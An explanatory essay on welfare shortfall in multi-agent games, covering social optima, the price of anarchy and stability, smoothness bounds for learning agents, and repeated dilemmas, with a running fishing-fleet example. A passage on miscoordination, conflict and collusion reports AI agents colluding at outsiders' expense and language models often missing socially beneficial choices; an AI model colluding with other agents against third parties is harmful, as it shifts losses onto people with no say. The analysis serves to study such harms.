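# Welfare shortfall as a measure of harm in multi-agent games

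## Games, payoffs and the social optimum

Welfare shortfall is the gap between the most value that a group of interacting agents could have produced and the value they did produce. Economists have long studied such losses in wage bargaining and in shared fisheries and pastures. AI researchers took up the idea more recently because companies now deploy software agents that trade, negotiate and draw on common resources for different owners. Such an agent can do what its owner wants while the group as a whole produces less value than it could have.

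Measuring welfare shortfall requires a list of the actions available to the agents and a number for how much each outcome is worth to each agent, both of which game theory provides. It also requires deciding whose gains and losses to count in the total, and this choice can change which outcome is best.

In game theory, a *game* is a situation in which the result of each agent's action depends on what the other agents do. It has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A *strategy* is a plan that covers every point at which the player has to choose. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good a result is for one player, as judged by that player. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes two people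 to bring down, or hunt a hare, which takes one. If both hunt the stag, each gets 2. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both hunters chasing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. The hare equilibrium is stable because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would get nothing, but both hunters would prefer the stag equilibrium. So an outcome's stability is no evidence that it is good. Players can also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which gives each plain strategy a probability. The payoff is then an average weighted by those probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

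An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible outcome would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Outcomes that look fair can fail this test. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) specifies a benchmark task in which two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. The even split is inefficient because each would get 200 by taking all of the good it prefers.

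*Social welfare* is one number that combines the payoffs of everyone counted, by default their sum. The even split scores 300 and the specialised one 400. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, not anybody's wellbeing, and this is the sense needed for games between software agents. The *social optimum* is the feasible outcome with the highest social welfare. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) pictures it as the choice of a central planner who ignores the order of moves and assigns the final agreements.

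The welfare shortfall of the even split is therefore 400 − 300 = 100. If one agent instead gets all 300 and the other gets 0, the shortfall is again 100. This outcome, unlike the even split, is Pareto efficient, because any change would make the agent who has everything worse off. A shortfall computed from the sum does not distinguish the two outcomes, because it measures how much value is lost and not how the remaining value is divided.

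A *social dilemma* is a game in which each agent can gain by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Many dilemmas play out over time. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained up to seven learning agents to pick apples from shared patches in a simulated world. Apples regrow more slowly when fewer remain in a patch, and a bare patch never recovers. The picker keeps the whole apple, but slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone. Groups of two to four agents sustained the harvest, but it collapsed in groups of five or more.

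In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game over multiple rounds. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1. A stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is therefore worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … at the start. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. At γ = 0.5 it is worth only 6, so an agent this impatient would prefer a single payoff of 7 in the first round to the whole stream.

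In a *bargaining game* the parties try to agree on how to divide something, and each gets its *disagreement payoff* if they fail. For a union in a wage dispute, that might be strike pay. In the simplest version, two sides name their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than the total, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs.

An *externality* is an effect of an agent's choice on others that is not counted in the agent's own payoff. Pollution is the standard example. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a learning agent could move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly with moderate emissions, or take a detour that reduced existing pollution at a loss to itself. Guided only by its own reward, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, and social welfare stayed low. A simple subsidy for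 cleaner behaviour raised welfare. Externalities can also arise without physical damage. In the bargaining game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), three players trade chips, and every trade between two of them changes what they hold and therefore which trades are still open to the third.

### Two agents and a yield of 10

In a small example game, two agents draw on a resource that yields 10, and each demands either 3 (modest) or 6 (greedy). If the demands fit within the yield, each agent receives what it demanded. If both demand 6, the total is 12, so bargaining breaks down and neither receives anything. The disagreement payoff is therefore 0.

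Other people, the *outsiders*, live off the same resource. The game affects their payoffs, but they make no choice in it. Together they receive 6 when neither agent is greedy, 2 when one is, and −2 when both are. For example, the agents could be two fishing fleets on a lake and the outsiders a village on the shore, where a modest catch leaves fish for the village and a fight between the fleets wrecks the spawning grounds. The three payoffs are stipulated, and the calculations do not depend on this example. *Players-only welfare* is the sum of the two agents' payoffs, and *all-parties welfare* adds the outsiders' combined payoff.

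| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Players-only welfare | Outsiders | All-parties welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modest | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Only agent 1 greedy | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Only agent 2 greedy | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Both greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

If only the players' payoffs count, the social optimum is for exactly one agent to be greedy. The players then get 9 units in total, which is the most they can get because no pair of permitted demands adds up to 10, so the leftover unit is not part of any shortfall. Two modest agents leave 4 units unclaimed. This outcome is Pareto inefficient for the two of them, because agent 1 could switch to the greedy demand and gain 3 without reducing agent 2's payoff.

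But it reduces the outsiders' welfare by 4. When the total includes them, the outcome in which both agents are modest becomes the optimum, with 12 against 11. Including the outsiders doesn't change the agents' options or payoffs.

A modest demand earns an agent 3 whatever its opponent does. A greedy demand earns 6 if the opponent is modest and 0 if the opponent is greedy. Each agent's best reply is therefore the opposite of its opponent's demand, so the two outcomes with exactly one greedy agent are both Nash equilibria.

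The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent is greedy half the time. Let p be the probability that the other agent is greedy. A modest demand brings 3 for certain and a greedy one brings 6 × (1 − p) on average. These are equal when p = ½, so neither agent can gain by changing its own probability. Each of the four rows of the table then occurs a quarter of the time. Average players-only welfare is (6 + 9 + 9 + 0) / 4 = 6, which is 3 below the optimum, and average all-parties welfare is 8, which is 4 below. Each agent averages 3, the same as a modest demand guarantees, because the losses from breakdowns cancel the gains from greedy demands that succeed.

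This game closely resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same set of equilibria for Chicken, two in which one side yields and a mixed one that carries the risk of a crash. However, in textbook Chicken a player does worse by yielding alone than when both yield, whereas here a modest agent gets 3 either way.

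Whether the game is a social dilemma depends on the definition and on whether outsiders are counted. It is one by the loose definition above, because each agent gains by turning greedy on a modest partner, and both do better when both are modest than when both are greedy. Willis and colleagues add a stricter condition, that the group's total must be higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects. If modesty is cooperation, the game fails this condition when the total covers only the players, since turning modest alongside a modest partner lowers the total from 9 to 6. It meets the condition when the total includes outsiders, since the total is then 12 when both agents are modest, 11 when one is, and −2 when neither is. Willis and colleagues sum over players alone, so including outsiders stretches their definition, but the extension seems natural.

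### What the sum takes for granted

All of this assumes that it makes sense to add up different players' payoffs, which standard game theory does not justify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a payoff expresses one player's evaluation of outcomes, and comparisons between players play no role in the theory. Adding payoffs requires the further assumption that a unit is worth the same to everyone.

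Weighting the two agents equally is a mild assumption, as both receive shares of the same yield. Cobben and colleagues defend the sum in their own games similarly, since their players face mirror-image payoffs and equal weights are therefore not arbitrary. Outsiders have no mirror-image position in the game, and the optimum depends on how much their payoffs count. If a unit of outsider payoff counts for w units of player payoff, the total is 6 + 6w when both agents are modest and 9 + 2w when one is greedy. Modesty by both is the optimum only when w is above ¾. At a weight of ½, the optimum is one greedy agent.

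Cobben and colleagues compare the sum of payoffs with two other ways of combining them. One uses the payoff of the worse-off player, after the philosopher John Rawls, and the other uses the product of the two players' gains over their lowest payoffs, after Nash. The three formulas gave the same best outcomes in 90% of 1,535 scenarios in which two parties face a high-stakes choice. They differed only in Chicken, where the sum is often the same for mutual cooperation as for an outcome in which one side gives way.

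In the game with a yield of 10, when only the players are counted, the sum and the product are both higher with one greedy agent (the product by 18 to 9), and the worse-off measure gives a tie. When the outsiders are counted as a third party, the sum and the worst-off measure are both higher under modesty, and the product ties at 72. Counting the outsiders therefore shifts the result towards modesty under all three measures.

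### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures of interaction between AI agents by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. *Conflict* covers any inefficient outcome, meaning one off the Pareto frontier, among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The definition is deliberately broad and includes overfishing a lake as well as war. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the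 group wants, such as firms jointly keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

Miscoordination is a shortfall almost by definition, since Hammond and colleagues measure it by how far the agents fall short of the best they could do for their common goal. At the other extreme, in a game like chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the total payoff never changes and there is no shortfall to measure.

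Conflict lies between these and is the measure's main target. The clearest case is when both agents are greedy, which leaves them 9 below the players-only optimum. Cobben and colleagues found evidence that AI systems often miss the optimum in games of this general kind. They asked 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to advise one party in each scenario, and the models failed to choose the socially beneficial action in 39% of cases. On average, 77% of the models' choices were beneficial in Chicken, compared with 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike a shortfall, a failure rate does not distinguish a near miss from a disaster.

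However, shortfall and conflict do not match exactly. If outsiders are not counted, two modest agents are off the Pareto frontier and so in "conflict", although nobody is quarrelling. When one agent is greedy, the outcome is Pareto efficient even with outsiders counted, because the greedy agent would lose 3 by returning to modesty. The all-parties shortfall is still 1. The outsiders would gain 4 if the agent returned to modesty, so they could in principle offer it between 3 and 4 to do so, but the game has no way for them to make the offer.

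The choice of whose payoffs to count matters most when agents collude. If the two agents toss a coin before each round to decide which of them will be greedy, they never clash, they average 4.5 each, and their players-only shortfall is zero. But the outsiders get 2, compared with 6 when both agents are modest, and all-parties welfare is 1 lower. The players-only shortfall measures failures to cooperate, so it misses harm caused by successful cooperation. To capture that harm, the sum has to include the outsiders' payoffs.

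## How the shortfall is computed

The welfare shortfall of an outcome s is W(o) − W(s), where W is social welfare and o is the social optimum. It is measured in the same units as the payoffs. When the outcome depends on chance or mixed strategies, W(s) is the expected welfare. The social optimum does not account for limits on what the agents know or can enforce. Welfare at a *second-best optimum*, which does account for them, is often lower, but computing it requires a model of those limits.

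In the mixed equilibrium of the game with a yield of 10, the all-parties shortfall is 12 − 8 = 4. Because W(s) is an average over outcomes, the shortfall is the sum of each outcome's loss times its probability. When both agents are greedy, welfare is −2, which is 14 below the optimum. This breakdown happens a quarter of the time, so it contributes 14 × ¼ = 3.5. One-sided greed lowers welfare by 1 and happens half the time, so it contributes 0.5. When both agents are modest, welfare is at the optimum and the contribution is zero. Breakdown therefore accounts for seven eighths of the shortfall, even though one-sided greed is twice as common.

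### Ratios and normalised gaps

A shortfall of 4 matters much more in a game worth 12 than in one worth 12,000. To compare games of different sizes, many authors use the *efficiency ratio*, W(o) / W(s), which equals 1 when there is no shortfall. In the mixed equilibrium it is 12 / 8 = 1.5. Others invert the ratio to get the share of the optimum that the agents achieve, which here is two thirds.

A third option is to divide the shortfall by the difference in welfare between the best and worst feasible outcomes. If w is the outcome with the lowest welfare, this *normalised gap* is (W(o) − W(s)) / (W(o) − W(w)). It runs from 0 at the optimum to 1 at the worst outcome. In the example, welfare ranges from −2 to 12, so the normalised gap is 4 / 14, or about 0.29.

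The three measures respond differently to changes in the payoffs. Suppose the outsiders get 4 more in every outcome, perhaps because the village by the lake has a second income that the fleets do not affect. The optimum is then 16 and the equilibrium averages 12. The agents behave as before and do the same damage, and the difference is still 4, but the ratio falls to 16 / 12. The table gives this case and two others, all for the mixed equilibrium.

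| Measure | Original payoffs | Outsiders get 4 more | All payoffs doubled | Outsiders left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Normalised gap | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The difference depends on the unit of measurement, and the ratio depends on where zero is. The normalised gap depends on neither, but it does depend on the worst possible outcome, which may be one that nobody would ever choose. If the agents could also poison the lake, bringing total welfare to −88, the range would be 100 and the same equilibrium would have a normalised gap of 0.04. I would trust the normalised gap for comparing several sets of agents in one game, but much less for comparing different games.

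The last column shows that the choice of formula affects the result. When the outsiders are included, the measured loss is larger using the difference, unchanged using the ratio, and smaller using the normalised gap.

The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare can be undefined or misleading when welfare can change sign. If the outsiders get 8 less in every outcome, the optimum is 4 and the equilibrium averages 0, so the ratio is undefined. If they get 10 less, the ratio is 2 / −2 = −1. If they get 16 less, it is −4 / −8 = 0.5, which would normally mean that the equilibrium is better than the optimum. The difference between the optimum and the equilibrium average is 4 in all three cases.

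Researchers who use ratios usually rule such cases out in advance. *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in capacity allocation game for self-managed networks* (Gąsior and Drwal, 2012) requires all payoffs to have the same sign and restricts its utility functions accordingly. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) assumes the optimum is above zero. These assumptions are mild for network traffic, but less so when the total includes outsiders, whose losses are negative numbers. Even with the original payoffs, the ratio for a breakdown is 12 / −2 = −6, which has no sensible interpretation.

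### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

A game can have several equilibria with different shortfalls, so a measure of the loss from self-interest has to specify which equilibrium it uses. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, chose the worst one. They wanted to know how much performance a network like the internet loses because nobody coordinates its users. Computer scientists could already measure the loss from not knowing the future and from limited computing power, and this new measure was meant to do the same for a lack of coordination.

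In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, agents send traffic over parallel links, and each agent's delay equals the total traffic on its link. If two agents with one unit of traffic each have two identical links, the optimum is for them to use different links, and the longest delay is 1. Picking links at random is also an equilibrium. The agents then share a link half the time and each have a delay of 2, so the longest delay averages 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that no equilibrium on two identical links is worse than 1.5 times the optimum, however many agents there are. They called this worst-case ratio the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) adopted it in the journal version of their paper.

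For games with payoffs, the *price of anarchy* is W(o) divided by the lowest welfare at any equilibrium. The *price of stability* is W(o) divided by the highest welfare at any equilibrium. (For costs the fractions turn over, so that a larger number is still worse.)

The price of stability is useful when somebody can propose a plan but cannot enforce it. Self-interested agents will keep to such a plan only if it is an equilibrium, so the best equilibrium is the best plan on offer. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues interpret it this way in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. A high price of stability means good advice will not be enough and the rules or incentives have to change. If the price of anarchy is high and the price of stability is low, the agents mainly need help finding the right equilibrium.

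The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ greatly. In the network that Gąsior and Drwal study, each link divides its capacity among the data flows that cross it, and a flow's rate is the smallest share it gets on any link. If every flow crosses at least two links, all links allocating nothing is an equilibrium, because no link can restart a flow alone. The price of anarchy is then unbounded. But if each link's payoff is the total utility of the flows that cross it, the optimum is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

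In the game with a yield of 10, all-parties welfare is 11 at the two equilibria with one greedy agent and 8 at the mixed equilibrium. The maximum is 12, so the price of anarchy is 12 / 8 = 1.5 and the price of stability is 12 / 11, or about 1.09. If only the players count, the two ratios are 1.5 and 1. A mediator could therefore remove the whole players-only loss by telling the agents which of them should be greedy. However, no advice that the agents would follow in a single round can raise all-parties welfare to 12, because that requires both agents to be modest, which is not an equilibrium.

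The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria are counted. Excluding mixed strategies lowers the all-parties figure from 1.5 to 1.09. The price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium and doesn't measure how often agents end up there.

### Bounds for agents that are still learning

Roughgarden points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) that a limit on the loss at equilibrium is of little use if the agents never reach one. They may fail to settle on one of several equilibria, the equilibria may be too hard to compute, or the agents may be learning and keep adjusting their behaviour from round to round. Roughgarden found that many proofs about the price of anarchy share a simple structure, and that any such proof also applies to a large class of learning agents.

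Write uᵢ(s) for player i's payoff in outcome s, and uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for what player i would get by switching to its part in the optimum while everyone else carries on as in s. A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every outcome s,

Σᵢ uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(o) − μW(s).

The left side adds up what each player would get by making one of these switches alone. With positive λ and μ, the condition roughly means that this total is high when welfare is far below the optimum. If the players are not making these switches, welfare cannot be too low.

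Suppose s is a Nash equilibrium and welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. Then

W(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(o) − μW(s).

The first inequality holds because no player at an equilibrium gains by switching alone. The second is the smoothness condition. Adding μW(s) to both ends gives (1 + μ)W(s) ≥ λW(o). If μ is above −1, welfare at any equilibrium is therefore at least λ / (1 + μ) times the optimum, and the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ) / λ.

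One of Roughgarden's examples is a class of games that includes firms choosing where to build facilities. These games are (1, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Another example is traffic on roads where delay increases linearly with the number of drivers. This satisfies the cost version of the condition with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so total delay at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

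The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to compare each player's payoff with what one fixed alternative would bring, and a much weaker assumption is enough for that. An agent has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average payoff is at least what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others, apart from a gap that shrinks towards zero. Several simple learning algorithms have this property. If every agent has it, the same steps work on averages over the rounds. The players' average payoffs add up to at least what the fixed switches to oᵢ would have earned, and the smoothness condition holds in each round. Average welfare is therefore at least λ / (1 + μ) of the optimum, less an error that vanishes as the game goes on, even if play never converges.

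The guarantee also weakens gradually as agents have more to gain by switching strategies. If each agent gets only 90% of what its best alternative would bring, the floor for a (1, 1)-smooth game falls from 50% of the optimum to about 47%.

The bound can be loose in a particular game. In the yield game with only the players counted, let o be the outcome in which agent 1 is greedy and agent 2 is modest. The left side of the condition is smallest when agent 2 actually plays greedy. Agent 1 would then get 0 from a greedy demand and agent 2 would get 3 from a modest one, for a total of 3. The best guarantee available from the condition is therefore 3 out of a possible 9, with λ = ⅓ and μ = 0. But a modest demand always earns 3, so the combined payoff of two agents without regret must average at least 6, which is exactly what they get in the mixed equilibrium.

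#### When outsiders count

When welfare includes outsiders, it is no longer the sum of the players' payoffs. The proof still works if those payoffs never add up to more than W(s). Roughgarden uses this for auctions in which W includes the revenue of the seller, who makes no choice in the game and can only gain from it. In the yield game, the condition fails in the most harmful outcome, where both agents are greedy, because their payoffs add up to 0 and all-parties welfare is −2.

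Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, fix this. Their interest is in tolls and similar incentives, which change what each driver pays without being part of the total delay that the planner cares about. They show that ordinary smoothness bounds are not tight in such cases, and they correct the condition by adding the mismatch between welfare and the players' payoffs. In terms of payoffs, the new condition is

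Σᵢ uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ uᵢ(s) + W(s) ≥ λW(o) − μW(s).

At an equilibrium, the first two terms sum to at most zero, so W(s) is at least as large as the right side and the earlier conclusion follows. That conclusion extends to no-regret play as before.

For all-parties welfare in the yield game, the corrected condition holds in all four outcomes with λ = 5/13 and μ = −4/13. The guaranteed fraction is 5/9, and 5/9 of 12 is 6⅔. This is lower than the 8 of the worst Nash equilibrium, and agents without regret can average this little. They do so if play rotates through three outcomes: agent 1 greedy, agent 2 greedy, both greedy. Each agent then averages (6 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 3. An agent would also have averaged 3 by always being modest, and only 2 by always being greedy, since the opponent is modest in one round out of three, so neither agent has any regret. All-parties welfare averages (11 + 11 − 2) /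 3 = 6⅔, a shortfall of 5⅓.

If the third outcome in the rotation is mutual modesty, each agent averages 4, the same as it would have averaged by always being greedy. Welfare is then 11⅓, higher than at any Nash equilibrium. Agents can therefore have no regret across a wide range of results, and an analysis limited to Nash equilibria misses the best and the worst of them.

*Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2023) holds each agent to a higher standard. It compares agents with the best sequence of actions in hindsight, allowing a limited number of changes, instead of the best single action. This protects the individual agent better, but it does not change the worst-case welfare in a fixed game that the agents repeat for long enough.

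The higher standard matters when the game changes. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) simulates two sellers who set prices with a standard no-regret algorithm. Halfway through the season, customers become more sensitive to price, and each seller's best price drops from high to low. The sellers converge on the high price in the first half but fail to converge on the low one in the second. Algorithms that track a changing benchmark can follow such shifts if the shifts are not too frequent, and they have better welfare guarantees. A smoothness bound for ordinary no-regret agents therefore applies to a fixed game, whereas real markets and fisheries usually change.

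### Sums, minimums and products

All these formulas also work when W is the worst-off player's payoff or the *Nash product* of the players' gains instead of the *utilitarian* sum. Each player's gain is usually measured from its disagreement payoff dᵢ, so the product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ). The product rises with the total gain, but for a given total it is highest when the gains are equal, so it gives equality more weight than the sum does and less than the worst-off player's payoff does.

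The same outcome is often best by all three measures, as Cobben and colleagues found for their two-party scenarios, but the measures can also differ sharply. Suppose 100 people divide an estate that each of them values at 100 in total. Ninety care only about how much land they get. Each of the other ten wants only one particular district, a different tenth of the estate. Giving each of the ten their district produces the highest sum, 1,000. An equal division, in which the ten get their shares inside their own districts, is worth 1 to each of the ninety and 10 to each of the ten, for a total of 190. By the sum, the equal division has a shortfall of 810. By the worst-off measure and by the Nash product with a baseline of zero, the division with the highest sum gets the lowest possible score, because ninety people get nothing.

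When outcomes depend on chance, the sum has a practical advantage, because the average of the sum equals the sum of the averages. With the other measures, it matters whether one averages the payoffs before or after applying the measure. If the two agents in the yield game toss a coin to decide who is greedy, each expects 4.5, so the worst-off agent's expected payoff is 4.5, compared with 3 when both are modest. But after the toss one agent always gets 3, so if the worst-off agent is identified after the toss, that agent's payoff is still 3.

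In the traffic model of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, the size of the shortfall depends on whether one averages over random outcomes before or after identifying the worst-off agent. If there are as many agents as links, and each agent sends one unit of traffic over a link chosen at random, each agent's expected delay is less than twice the optimum, however large the network. But the average of the longest delay, which they chose as the social cost, grows without limit as links and agents are added in equal numbers.

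### Comparing one party's payoff with another's

In standard decision theory, payoffs represent a person's choices among risky options on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change that player's behaviour, but it can change which outcome is socially optimal.

Doubling agent 1's payoffs in the yield game doesn't change either agent's best replies, so the mixed equilibrium stays at one half. All-parties welfare becomes 15 when both are modest, 17 when only agent 1 is greedy, 14 when only agent 2 is greedy and −2 when both are. The optimum moves from mutual modesty to greed by agent 1 alone, and the shortfall of the mixed equilibrium grows from 4 to 6. Observing the agents' choices could not show which of the two payoff tables is right. This is a practical problem for software agents, since a designer may have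 chosen the scale of the reward for convenience in training.

The worst-off measure has the same weakness, with a different result. If only the players count, it ties mutual modesty with greed by one agent, and the doubling breaks the tie in favour of greed by agent 2, which gives both agents 6. The Nash product keeps the same ranking, because doubling one player's gains doubles every product. It avoids the weakness by discarding all information about how much a gain matters to one party relative to another, which is sometimes what one wants to know.

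The best-known argument for adding payoffs is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that each person's preferences among risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. To get equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer with the same chance of being any member of society. This observer has to compare being one person with being another. Harsanyi thought people routinely make such comparisons by putting themselves in somebody else's place, but Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that no scientific test could confirm them.

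Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. In the yield game, the total is the same whether only agent 1 or only agent 2 is greedy, so a ranking based on the sum must be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss to decide between them. Diamond thought society could reasonably prefer the toss because it gives both agents a fair chance. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark raised a more basic problem. The numbers in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people choose among gambles. Without a separate argument that they also measure how well off people are, the theorem only shows how to represent preferences and gives no reason to maximise total wellbeing.

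I think the theorem gives people who accept its axioms a reason to use *some* weighted sum, but the weights have to come from elsewhere. If the payoffs are all in tonnes of fish or all in money, equal weights are the default, though a tonne of fish may matter more to a poor village than to a rich fleet.

Another common remedy is to rescale each party's payoffs so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. This makes the result independent of the original scales, but the rule is arbitrary. In the yield game, the agents' payoffs run from 0 to 6 and the outsiders' from −2 to 6. After rescaling, mutual modesty and one-sided greed both score 2. If the game also had an outcome that gave the outsiders −6, their range would widen and each unit of their payoff would count for less. Mutual modesty would still score 2, but one-sided greed would score 2.17 and become the optimum, even though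 the added outcome never occurs.

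## Repeated dilemmas

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, self-interest alone produces a shortfall. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so both defect. Social welfare is then 2, compared with 6 if both cooperate, so the shortfall is 4. Neither player has made a mistake, so cleverer or better-informed players would do no better.

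If the same players meet again, a defection today can affect how the opponent acts tomorrow. In the strategy known as *grim trigger*, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Suppose both players use it, with a discount factor of γ. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 / (1 − γ). Defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ / (1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

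3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ ½. At exactly ½, both plans are worth 6. Above ½, the threat of permanent defection makes cooperation the better choice.

A threat works only if the players would carry it out. Here they would, because a player who expects the opponent to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. Grim trigger is therefore a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which means no player could gain by departing from the plan at any point, even after somebody has broken it.

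The discount factor can also stand for the probability that another round will follow. Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in that round, since there would be no future cooperation to lose. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Permanent punishment loses a lot of welfare if a player defects by accident. The players could instead defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation, which loses less welfare but requires more patient players. The defector loses 2 in each punishment round, the same as the original gain, so k rounds are enough to deter defection if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ ≥ 1. One round is never enough. Two rounds are enough if γ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. At γ = 0.9, unbroken cooperation is worth 60 to the pair. One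 accidental defection at the start reduces this by 37 under grim trigger and by about 8 under a two-round punishment.

### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It uses each player's *security level*, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. For any pattern of play that gives every player an average payoff above its security level, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with the same average payoffs if γ is close enough to 1. The players follow the pattern, and if one of them departs from it, the others keep that player's payoff low for long enough to cancel the gain.

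In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level is 1 because a player can guarantee at least that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than this, but so do much worse arrangements. If agent 1 defects alone in three out of every five rounds and both cooperate in the other two, agent 1 averages 4.2 and agent 2 averages 1.2. If both are patient enough, agent 2 will accept this when the alternative is 1 in every round. Unconditional defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because nobody gains by cooperating alone.

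So the folk theorem shows that good outcomes can be equilibria, but not that players will reach them. An equilibrium requires only that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and many different sets of expectations can be self-fulfilling in this way. In the terms of the previous section, repetition lowers the price of stability from 3 to 1 once γ reaches ½, but the price of anarchy stays at 3. If patient agents still end up with a total of 2, their incentives alone don't explain it, since the same incentives would also have supported a total of 6. The explanation has to include what they expected of each other, which may depend on communication, custom or how the first few rounds went.

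### Repeating the game with a yield of 10

In the running example, the agents can take turns being greedy. This gives them the same averages as the coin toss in the first section and is worth 11 a round to all parties. Taking turns requires no threats or patience, because each round's outcome is already a Nash equilibrium of the single game.

Turn-taking is a large improvement on the mixed equilibrium, raising average all-parties welfare from 8 to 11. But the outsiders average 2 in both cases, so the whole gain goes to the two agents, who no longer lose anything to breakdowns.

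Permanent mutual modesty would be worth 12 a round, but the agents cannot sustain it, however patient they are. Each agent's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself, is 3, because a modest demand always earns 3. An agent that turns greedy gains 3 immediately, and no punishment can push its later payoffs below the 3 a round it was already getting. The outsiders, who bear the harm, cannot reward modesty or punish greed.

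The agents could sustain modesty in *some* rounds if cheating meant losing the benefits of turn-taking in the others. Suppose they repeat a cycle of one or more rounds of mutual modesty, followed by one greedy turn each. If an agent is greedy out of turn, the other punishes it by being greedy in every later round, which limits the offender to 3 per round. The table gives averages per round and the discount factor at which neither agent gains by cheating.

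| Pattern | Each agent | Outsiders | All-parties welfare | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking only | 4.5 | 2 | 11 | any |
| Modest in 1 round of 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 11.33 | 0.75 |
| Modest in 8 rounds of 10 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 0.93 |
| Always modest | 3 | 6 | 12 | none |

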